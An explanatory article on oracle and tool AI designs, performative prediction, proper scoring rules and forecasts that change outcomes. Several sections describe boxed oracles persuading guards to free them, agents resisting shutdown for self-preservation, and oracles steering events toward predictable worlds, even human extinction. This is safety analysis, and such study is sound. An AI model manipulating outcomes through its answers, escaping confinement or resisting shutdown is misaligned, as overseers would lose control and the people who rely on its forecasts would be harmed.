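# Why AI systems that only answer questions or make predictions might still be dangerous

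## What is an oracle AI, and why might it be safer than an agent?

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. Some researchers have proposed building oracles instead of agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, to get the benefits of very capable AI with less risk of losing control of it. The idea is appealing because most accounts of an AI catastrophe begin with a system that pursues a goal nobody intended and resists attempts to stop it. A system that only answers questions seems to have no goal to pursue and no means of resisting. Critics reply that answers alone can do a lot of damage, and that a system good enough to give very useful answers may also have goals.

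### Oracles, agents and predictors

Suppose a hospital asks an oracle how to cure a disease. The oracle returns text, perhaps a list of candidate drugs with an estimated chance that each one works, and then stops. Doctors can test the drugs, debate the list or reject it.

An agent is a system in which training or a search at run time selects outputs based on the outcomes they bring about. If the hospital gave the same problem to an agent, the agent might read the literature, order compounds from a supplier, write to a laboratory to arrange a trial, look at the results and change its plan. It would send each message because it estimated that doing so would bring a cure closer.

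Oracles and agents both rely on optimization, which means selecting from many possibilities the ones that score well on some criterion. Finding a useful drug among millions of molecules takes a lot of optimization, whether an oracle or an agent does it. But an oracle selects answers that are likely to be true, while an agent trying to cure a patient selects actions that are likely to lead to a cure. Much of the dispute over oracles is about whether that difference remains once the system is very capable.

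Designers can build an oracle from a predictor, a system trained to estimate what is true or what will happen. The predictor does not need to understand requests for advice, because ordinary software can ask it how likely a patient is to recover on each drug and then sort the results. Software that feeds a model inputs, calls it repeatedly, and carries out or passes on its outputs is called a scaffold. A scaffold that only sorts results can be harmless, but if it also orders the drugs and feeds the trial results back in, the model and scaffold together make an agent, even though nobody has changed the model.

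Building oracles is one form of agency restriction, which means any rule or design choice that keeps capable AI from pursuing goals or acting in the world on its own.

### From boxed oracles to the Scientist AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early debate. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) surveyed ways of controlling such a system. They assumed it would have human or greater intelligence, be confined to a single piece of hardware, have a reset switch, and receive background information through a read-only channel, according to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). Confining a system this way is called boxing. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

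A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains that caution is needed because a boxed AI may have goals of its own and be far better at persuasion than its guards. The evidence comes from five games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), played a boxed AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. The gatekeeper earned ten dollars by refusing, but Yudkowsky got out in three of the games. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence about how real security staff would behave, although an AI could also be more persuasive than a human player.

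The same paper makes a good argument for oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would want it to have their own values. If they set out to build a safe oracle, they would all want a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. That is a much shorter specification, so it should be easier to get right. LessWrong's page argues nearly the opposite about oracles that have goals. A very intelligent system has deep influence even through a narrow channel, so it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones, and anybody who could specify such goals could build a safe agent directly.

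The disagreement is about whether asking an oracle to answer accurately specifies its task well enough. It probably does for a question with one short answer. But "How can this disease be cured?" has many accurate answers, which differ in cost, side effects and what they leave out, so the oracle needs some criterion besides accuracy to choose among them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought people were wrong to start by imagining an agent, putting it in a box and then worrying about its escape. In a 2012 critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he offered Google Maps as a better example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver. He called this "tool AI", an idea that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces to his 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder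 of Skype.

Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two programs with two steps each. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the action's probable intermediate outcomes and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky believed that almost all existing software allowed this and that advanced AI probably would too.

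Yudkowsky had argued in an older essay that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. In his reply to Karnofsky, he criticized the seemingly harmless second step, displaying the answer. The full reason for a chess program's move is a search through more positions than any user could read. A tool therefore has to choose among many possible explanations by some criterion that refers to what the user will come to believe. Choosing words by their effect on a reader is already fairly close to what an agent does. The reply shows that "just display the answer" does not yet specify a design. It doesn't rule out a safe design, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did.

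Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared oracles with tools, genies and sovereigns. A tool, much as in Karnofsky's proposal, is not goal-directed. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously, possibly toward very long-range goals. As Katja Grace summarizes the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, since an owner who wants to confine a genie tightly might as well ask it for blueprints. But Bostrom also argued that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, an owner could ask an oracle what a sovereign would do next, and then do it. He concluded that which types are safer was less obvious than it seemed.

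The idea has attracted new interest since 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a highly capable predictor with no goals. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build it. The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is correct, averaging over the theories. For example, X might describe a patient and a drug, and Y might be "the patient recovers". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system resembles earlier oracles. They hope that scientists will use it to speed up research, that it can act as a guardrail by blocking harmful actions proposed by other AI systems, and that it will help people build even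 more capable AI safely.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the older warning that isolation offers little protection if the system is misaligned with its users, and adds that an oracle's advice can change the situation the advice is about.

### The three pillars of agency

LawZero's case rests on dividing agency into three parts, which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call pillars in *The Scientist AI*. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred one. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system can have each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

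Goal-directedness is the slippery one. The LawZero authors illustrate it with a classifier, and a little arithmetic makes the example clearer. Take a program that reads medical scans and reports a probability q that a tumour is present, when the true frequency for scans of that kind is p. Standard training penalizes the program by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The average penalty is

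−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p, so the accurate number scores best. If the designers decide to count tumours double, the first term doubles and the lowest point moves to q = 2p/(1 + p). A true 10% now comes out as about 18%. On LawZero's definition the second program has a preference and the first has none. It is a mild sort of preference, to be fair. The program overstates tumours, but nothing in the example would lead it to cause them.

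LawZero's argument depends on designers being able to limit an AI's affordances and goal-directedness and still have a usable intelligence. The model is a physical law such as gravity, which can be used to predict where an apple will land but has no preference about where it lands. A predictor that had learned enough regularities of this kind could estimate whether a drug will work, and its indifference to the result would not make the estimate less useful to doctors.

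Bengio and colleagues claimed that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk, and they restrict two for redundancy. The later overview by Fornasiere and colleagues claims only that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because an oracle always keeps one affordance. As Armstrong and O'Rorke pointed out in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) also says that question-answering systems have limited influence and don't need long-term goals, but warns that their influence may be less limited than one would naively expect. The amount of influence depends on who reads the answers. If a health ministry follows an answer without checking it,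 that answer can have about as much influence as the ministry itself.

### Why the absence of goals matters

Goals are a concern because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals favour the same means. The agent trying to cure the disease cannot cure anyone once it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal. More computers would speed up its search, more money would pay for more trials, and operators who might change its instructions are an obstacle. An agent trying to win at chess or fill a warehouse would have largely the same reasons to stay on, gain resources and keep its instructions from being changed. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on earlier papers by Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, are most concerned about self-preservation, because even for an agent without malice, the surest protection against being switched off may be to take away people's power to do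 it.

Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as something that has goals and acts in the world to accomplish them. The thesis therefore doesn't apply to an AI without goals, and the main hope behind oracles is that they won't have any.

Yudkowsky argues in his older essay that an oracle's goals can't be taken away. In LessWrong's version of the argument, an oracle has to pick the few correct beliefs out of a vast number of wrong ones, so it has at least the goal of being correct, and more computing power would help with that goal too. In the extreme case, the oracle converts everything outside its box into computers, killing everyone, to answer one question better.

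This argument has a gap, because a process can select correct answers without also evaluating actions, such as seizing computers, by how much they would improve its answers. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it prints a suggestion to collect some. It is harder to know whether training would reliably produce such a limited system, because it might instead produce an inner optimizer, a model that itself runs a search towards some objective, possibly not the one its designers trained it on.

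### Four things "non-agentic" can mean

People in this debate often call a system "non-agentic" without specifying which of several properties they have in mind. At least four are in play:

- Its training never rewarded outputs for their effects on the world. LawZero aims at this with consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what the system's deployed outputs cause.
- The model does not internally run a search towards a goal of its own.
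- It has no connection to anything it could act with, such as a browser, an email account or a laboratory robot.
- People use it by asking questions and thinking about the answers, and do not hand it a task to carry out in a loop.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. The boxed oracle of 2012 had no connections, but its designers had to allow for the possibility that it had goals. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to have no goals. A language model trained only to predict text has never been rewarded for changing the world, yet Fornasiere and colleagues note that a scaffold can easily give it goals, partly because it imitates the writing of humans, who are agents. They would also bar public users from asking what an expert would do in the user's position.

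Each of the main arguments that oracles are dangerous describes how a different safety property can fail. When forecasts change what they forecast, the training signal can come to depend on the effects of answers, even if nobody intended it to. If goals arise inside a predictor, the assumption about its inner workings is false. A reader who is willing to carry out an oracle's plan gives it a way to affect the world that it otherwise lacks. And people, often under commercial pressure, build oracles into scaffolds that let them act, which removes the restriction on how they are used.

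The leading AI systems of 2026 are mostly sold and used as agents. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues already saw the large companies heading in this direction. Developers start with a model that predicts text, then train it to follow instructions, reward it for good results through reinforcement learning, and connect it to software that lets it act. A company that wanted to offer an oracle today would have to deliberately skip or reverse several of these steps.

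## How can a prediction change the outcome it predicts?

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts if people act on it. When a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. When a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the larger payments make a default more likely. Researchers call these performative predictions, and an AI confined to answering questions can make them too.

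### The reaction function

Suppose an oracle announces a probability p that a concert will sell out. Let g(p) be the true probability of a sell-out once the public has heard p. The rule g is called the reaction function. If people like to go where others are going, it might be

g(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p.

The slope of g measures the oracle's influence. Here it is 0.2, so raising the announced probability by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two. Forecasts are at least partly self-fulfilling when g rises and self-defeating when it falls, as with the traffic app. If nobody reacts to the forecast, g is flat and the oracle's task is ordinary forecasting.

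An answer p is self-consistent if it is still correct after people react to it, so that g(p) = p. Suppose the oracle ignores how people will react and announces 0.7 based on past sales. Their reactions make the true probability 0.74, so the announcement is wrong. If the oracle announces 0.74 instead, the true probability becomes 0.748. Further corrections get smaller and converge to 0.75, the only self-consistent answer.

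### An old argument about economic forecasts

Economists worried that predictions could change outcomes long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, invalidating the forecast.

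A prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) told a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is failing, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Predicting the return of Halley's comet has no such effect on its orbit. Merton also mentioned "suicidal" prophecies, which don't come true because they change people's behaviour.

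Merton complained that whoever predicted the bank's failure would cite it as proof of having been right all along. Users of an oracle would have the same trouble, because they would see a long record of correct forecasts whether the oracle was good at foreseeing events or its readers kept making its forecasts come true.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a correct public forecast usually exists. For a single probability, let g(p) be the probability of the event if the forecast p is published. Since g(0) can't be below 0 and g(1) can't be above 1, the graph of g starts on or above the diagonal line y = p and ends on or below it. If g is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a self-consistent answer.

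People's reactions to a forecast sometimes change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the police send extra officers to a concert whenever the forecast chance of a dangerous crush reaches 50%, and the officers reduce the actual chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no correct forecast exists. The problem also arises in less contrived cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

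A forecaster that may randomize can get around this problem. It could announce 49% about four times in seven and 51% the rest of the time. Crushes would then happen about half the time, and the forecasts would pass a statistical test that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that pass large families of such tests however people react, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes their reaction.

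He also proved that these forecasts can be very poor. If the reaction function has g(0) = 0, g(½) = ½ and g(1) = 1, a forecaster that always announces 50% is exactly right about the probability but gives its users no information about what will happen. Announcing 0 or 1 would have predicted the outcome correctly every time. The 1954 proof guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several, and people may not like the one they get.

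### Stability and optimality

Machine learning theory mostly ignored all this until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a general framework. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results once people use that model. The average loss of the model on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

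A model's parameters affect both its loss and the data it is evaluated on, so a good model can be defined in two ways. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on this data would return the same model.

The concert shows how they come apart. Suppose the designers penalize the oracle by its squared error. If the oracle announces p, the event happens with probability g(p) and costs (1 − p)², and otherwise the penalty is p². The average works out as

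(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first term measures how far the announced probability p is from the event's actual probability, g(p). The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest when g(p) is one half. In ordinary forecasting, the announcement can't change the second term, so the forecaster does best by announcing the actual probability. A performative forecaster can reduce both terms because its announcement affects how likely the event is.

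At the stable answer, 0.75, the first term is zero and the second is 0.1875. If the oracle announces 0.833 instead, the true probability rises only to 0.767, so the announcement is wrong by nearly seven percentage points. But a sell-out has become a safer bet, and the total loss falls to 0.183. This is the lowest loss available, so 0.833 is the optimal answer. (Perdomo and colleagues work through the same calculation in symbols, for a biased coin.)

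A little calculus shows how large the error will be. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − ½),

where g′(p) is the slope. So unless the best report is 0 or 1, it misses the truth by the slope times its own distance from 50%. When forecasts are self-fulfilling the best-scoring report is more extreme than the truth, and when they are self-defeating it is less extreme.

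Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two terms as two ways to predict well. A video platform can learn what its viewers like, or it can steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does only the first, because each round takes the latest data as given, as the oracle did when it corrected itself from 0.7 to 0.74. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the model affects the data weakly enough. They also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions, so an oracle gains little by steering an audience that hardly reacts to it.

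### A founder asks whether her start-up will succeed

When the audience reacts strongly, there can be several self-consistent answers with very different consequences. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. An encouraging answer brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig gives the reaction function an exact form:

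g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

The part after the first p is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so each of these answers comes true if the oracle announces it. The table gives the results for these and a few other announcements.

| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
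| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In Heitzig's example, the start-up has a 40% chance if the oracle declines to answer. Announcing this 40% scares investors, and the chance drops to 31%. If the oracle keeps correcting its prediction to match the new chance, it announces 40%, 31%, 23%, 17% and so on down to 10%. A prediction of 80% would prove correct, but it is unstable. If the oracle starts slightly below 80%, repeated correction takes it down to 10%, and if it starts slightly above, up to 90%.

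The oracle can't choose among the three predictions by accuracy alone. Accuracy can rule out 0.8, which has an expected loss of 0.16, but 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09. Announcing 0.1 would probably cause the company to fail, while announcing 0.9 would probably cause it to succeed. Either answer would be truthful, and the founder's question doesn't determine which one she should get.

It gets worse if the oracle takes its own influence into account. Putting p = 0 into Heitzig's formula gives

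g(0) = (−0.1)(−0.8)(−0.9)(−25/36) = 0.05,

and putting in p = 1 gives

g(1) = 1 + (0.9)(0.2)(0.1)(−100/36) = 0.95.

Announcing that success is impossible and announcing that it is certain each give an expected loss of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Every other announcement gives a higher expected loss, so the two best-scoring answers are both false.

A different penalty doesn't solve the problem. Language models are trained with a logarithmic penalty, which is infinite if something happens after the model has given it a probability of zero, so an oracle trained this way would never announce 0 or 1. Under that penalty, Heitzig's formula gives a best announcement of about 0.975, which makes the true probability about 0.944. The expected loss is about 0.23, compared with 0.33 for an honest announcement of 0.1 or 0.9. The best pessimistic announcement loses about 0.26, so the two sides no longer tie.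 The oracle now does best by making the start-up succeed, but only because of a slight asymmetry in the curve, not because success would benefit the founder.

### What scoring rules can and cannot do

The squared and logarithmic penalties are both proper scoring rules, which means that an expert does best by reporting their true belief, provided that the report doesn't affect the event. John McCarthy stated that condition explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and most later work has assumed it implicitly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) drops the assumption and finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their forecasts.

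The most thorough treatment is *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023). They assume that a forecaster knows the reaction function g and reports whatever maximizes its expected score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if any false report has a lower expected score when the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. They prove that for every such rule, some reaction functions have exactly one self-consistent answer, but a different report scores higher. If g is drawn at random from a smooth enough family, the highest-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, except perhaps at the extremes of 0 and 1.

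A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post behind the paper, explained that the oracle earns points both for being accurate and for making the outcome more predictable, while a proper rule is designed to account only for accuracy. The commenter suspected that people are systematically overconfident for the same reason, since confidence can help them succeed.

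Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error in the best report is at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times a constant that depends on the scoring rule. For squared error on a yes-or-no question, the report can miss the truth by at most half the steepest slope of g. If that slope is 0.02, the report could be off by up to one percentage point, which hardly matters for most purposes.

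But an oracle can change the outcome a lot and still have a small error. In one of their examples, the only self-consistent answer is 0.8, and each percentage point the announcement drops below that lowers the true probability by 0.97 points. If the oracle announces 0, the true probability falls to 0.024. The announcement is then off by less than three percentage points, and its expected squared error is about 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest answer of 0.8. The oracle has made a likely event very unlikely, and anyone who checked its record would find it highly accurate.

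Designers can choose a better scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, up to a point. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the error as small as desired, given a limit on the slope. But the stakes must then vary enormously with the probability, so that a human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. If there are several self-consistent answers, these rules still favour the highest or the lowest. No such rule exists for questions with three or more possible outcomes. For any rule, there is some possible audience whose reaction would make the highest-scoring report wrong by an amount roughly proportional to the forecaster's influence, at least when that influence is small.

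The paper also includes simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reaction functions. The best-scoring report missed the true distribution by an average of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. That error is substantial, but it is weak evidence about real oracles, because nobody knows whether real audiences' reactions resemble these random functions.

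### Hidden incentives in training

These results all describe the report that would score best, but they don't show that a trained system would find it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this gap, focusing on the incentive to change future data so that it becomes easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there.

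In one simple test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore make the next round easier by giving a worse prediction in this one.

Under ordinary training, the program passed the test and predicted zero. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The penalty for errors didn't change, but with large populations the programs often learned to make high predictions. Copies that happened to do so got easier questions and scored better, so the outer loop made more copies of them.

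An outer loop isn't always necessary. In a second test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The researchers set it to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should have defected every time. But when it was trained with Q-learning, a standard learning method, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. The program usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which its earlier cooperation raised its reward, and Q-learning credited the current move instead of the earlier one.

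Another simulation modeled a news site on which showing users an article changes both their interests and their loyalty to the site. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The site typically ended up with a single type of user. The outer loop caused more drift than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit their influence on users.

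The experiments used toy worlds, and the researchers built an opportunity to shift the data into each one, so the results can't establish how large the effect would be on a real platform. They show that designers can't infer a system's incentives from its loss function alone. Machine learning developers routinely tune settings and keep the best-performing version. If they compare versions using data that those versions have influenced, the comparison can favour the ones that made their own data easier to predict.

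### Influence, selection and steering

People who warn about self-fulfilling oracles may be making any of three claims, and these need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an oracle's answers influence events. This requires only that readers act on the answers and can affect the event. It doesn't depend on how the oracle works internally, and a human economist or an opinion poll can have the same effect. Heitzig doesn't consider this influence a flaw, since people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn.

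A stronger claim is that something must pick among several self-consistent answers. Several exist only if the audience is very responsive to the prediction. Between two self-consistent answers, the true probability g must rise by as much as the announced probability p. If g is smooth, then at some point between them, raising the announcement by one percentage point must raise the true probability by at least one. In the start-up example, the slope of g at 0.8 is about 1.17. For the concert audience the slope is 0.2, so the oracle has only one self-consistent answer. Most audiences are probably more like the concert's, although the depositors of a shaky bank may not be.

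When several predictions are self-consistent, an oracle's choice among them needn't involve a motive. It could depend on where retraining started or on a line of code in a scaffold, and still be disastrous. Merton observed that when two nations believe war is inevitable, each arms against the other until the belief helps bring the war about. Suppose that for some pair of countries the self-consistent probabilities of war are 0.3 and 0.95. An oracle that reports 0.95 is honest, but its report helps to start a war. If its designers break ties by choosing the lowest expected squared error, they will get 0.95, which has an expected loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.21 for 0.3, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict.

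The strongest claim is that the system picks its answer in order to steer events. For this to be true, the system must represent how its answer affects the outcome, and either training or a search inside the model must select answers for the outcomes they produce. Steering doesn't require several self-consistent answers. The concert example has only one, and an oracle could still steer the outcome by announcing 0.833.

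*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, argues that training an oracle only on historical records doesn't determine whether it will take the effects of its own answers into account, because the records contain no cases in which its answer affected the result. A "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores these effects, and a "consequence-aware" one, which considers them, could fit the records equally well and differ only once people start to use the oracles. Hudson and Treutlein think a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, but this is a judgement, not an experimental finding. They also say it is at least plausible that many training procedures would by default produce an oracle that considers each prediction in isolation.

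Hudson and Treutlein's main example is a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true. An oracle that steers outcomes would choose whichever forecast makes prices more predictable. This could ruin many investors, but it would be far from a catastrophe. They extend the argument to catastrophe by noting that life is fairly chaotic, so the world might be easiest to predict if everybody had died or a hostile superintelligence had taken control of the survivors. An oracle that selects its answers for predictability would push toward such worlds, even if it had no hostility toward people.

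To push that far, the oracle would need much more influence than it has in any of the worked examples. Whatever number Heitzig's oracle announces, the start-up's chance of success stays between 5% and 95%, and the worst outcome the oracle can cause is the failure of one company. To do more, it would have to answer questions with much higher stakes, or give long answers that can change what people believe and build. People would also have to keep trusting it while their situation got worse. Finally, the oracle would have to benefit from the change. An oracle that treats each question separately gains nothing if the world is easier to predict next year. It would benefit if its training compared versions over long stretches of deployment, as Krueger's outer loop did on a small scale, or if it had acquired the goal of being accurate in the future for some other reason.

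## How strongly do people act on predictions in practice?

How strongly people act on a prediction depends on who they are and what they can do about it. Doctors who expect a comatose patient to die may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. Schools in Wisconsin had good forecasts of which students would drop out, but it isn't clear that the forecasts changed anyone's chance of graduating. The slope of the reaction function measures a forecast's influence. Nobody has measured this slope for an oracle AI, but there is evidence on doctors, voters, schools and chatbot users.

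### Medical forecasts that decide treatment

Hospitals often attach a rule to a forecast, such as treating only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above a cut-off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives the therapy only to patients with the best forecasts. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

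To see why the model still looks accurate, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the hospital treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of survival | 60% | 40% |
| Survivors when everyone got radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors under the new rule | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more people die, but the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with bad forecasts now do even worse. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

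Comparing the forecasts with actual survival rates would reveal the problem at first, because only 20% of patients with a 40% forecast now survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the forecast drops to 20% and stays correct for as long as doctors withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model whose probabilities are right both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where that made no difference to the outcome.

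A useful model can also seem to be failing because people act on its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If a high-risk forecast prompts extra care that keeps the patient well, the forecast turns out wrong.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which this kind of harm appeared without extreme treatment effects, but they used no patient data, so they can't estimate how often it happens.

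Cardiac arrest care provides evidence from real patients, with doctors making the forecasts. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,391 people at one centre who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, so nobody knows how they would have done with longer or more intensive treatment. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive.

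At least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of the cases, and all the reviewers did in 16%. For a chance of 10% or more, those figures were 14% and about 1%. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and their estimates are only opinions.

Doctors who withdraw life support almost completely determine the outcome, because they remove whatever chance of survival the patient had. But if that chance was 1%, acting on the forecast raised the probability of death by only one percentage point. Most of the pessimistic forecasts were probably about right, and the harm falls on a minority of patients whom nobody can identify afterwards. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates this with a 62-year-old man in a coma, whose doctors will never find out if his prognosis was wrong. More capable AI wouldn't automatically fix this. A predictor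 trained on hospital records would learn that such patients die, but the records can't show how many died because doctors expected them to.

### Elections, markets and schools

An election forecast comes with no rule for how to act on it, and millions of people each decide how to respond. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether a confident forecast keeps voters at home. The researchers first showed 4,151 Americans a made-up Senate race. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get 56.5%. People who read the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide.

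Another 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Voting cost a dollar, and players won two dollars if their team won and lost two if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4% when the forecast moved 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9% when it moved 40 points. Changing the projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

This is a slope of about 0.17 for turnout. The slope for who wins is probably much smaller, because a lopsided forecast gives both sides a reason to stay at home, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on which side was ahead. A forecast would change the winner only if it discouraged one side more than the other. Westwood and colleagues think this may have happened in the 2016 US presidential election, because the websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, but a game can't show whether it did.

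Studies of real elections have had mixed results. In French overseas territories, turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, which leave much less doubt than a forecast does. Postcards telling Americans that a race was close had no detectable effect, though many people may never have read them.

Traders can react to predictions faster than voters, and as readily to wrong predictions as to good ones. On the night of the 2018 US midterms, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House because its model handled partial vote counts incorrectly. The Republicans' odds on a betting site rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts blamed the forecast because little else was happening at the time. This is a single incident, but it shows that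 an incorrect forecast from a trusted source can move markets within minutes.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System had much less effect, although its forecasts were good. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) examined data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. About 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. The study estimated the effect of the label itself by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off (regression discontinuity). Being placed in the higher-risk group raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the system may have helped somewhat or not at all.

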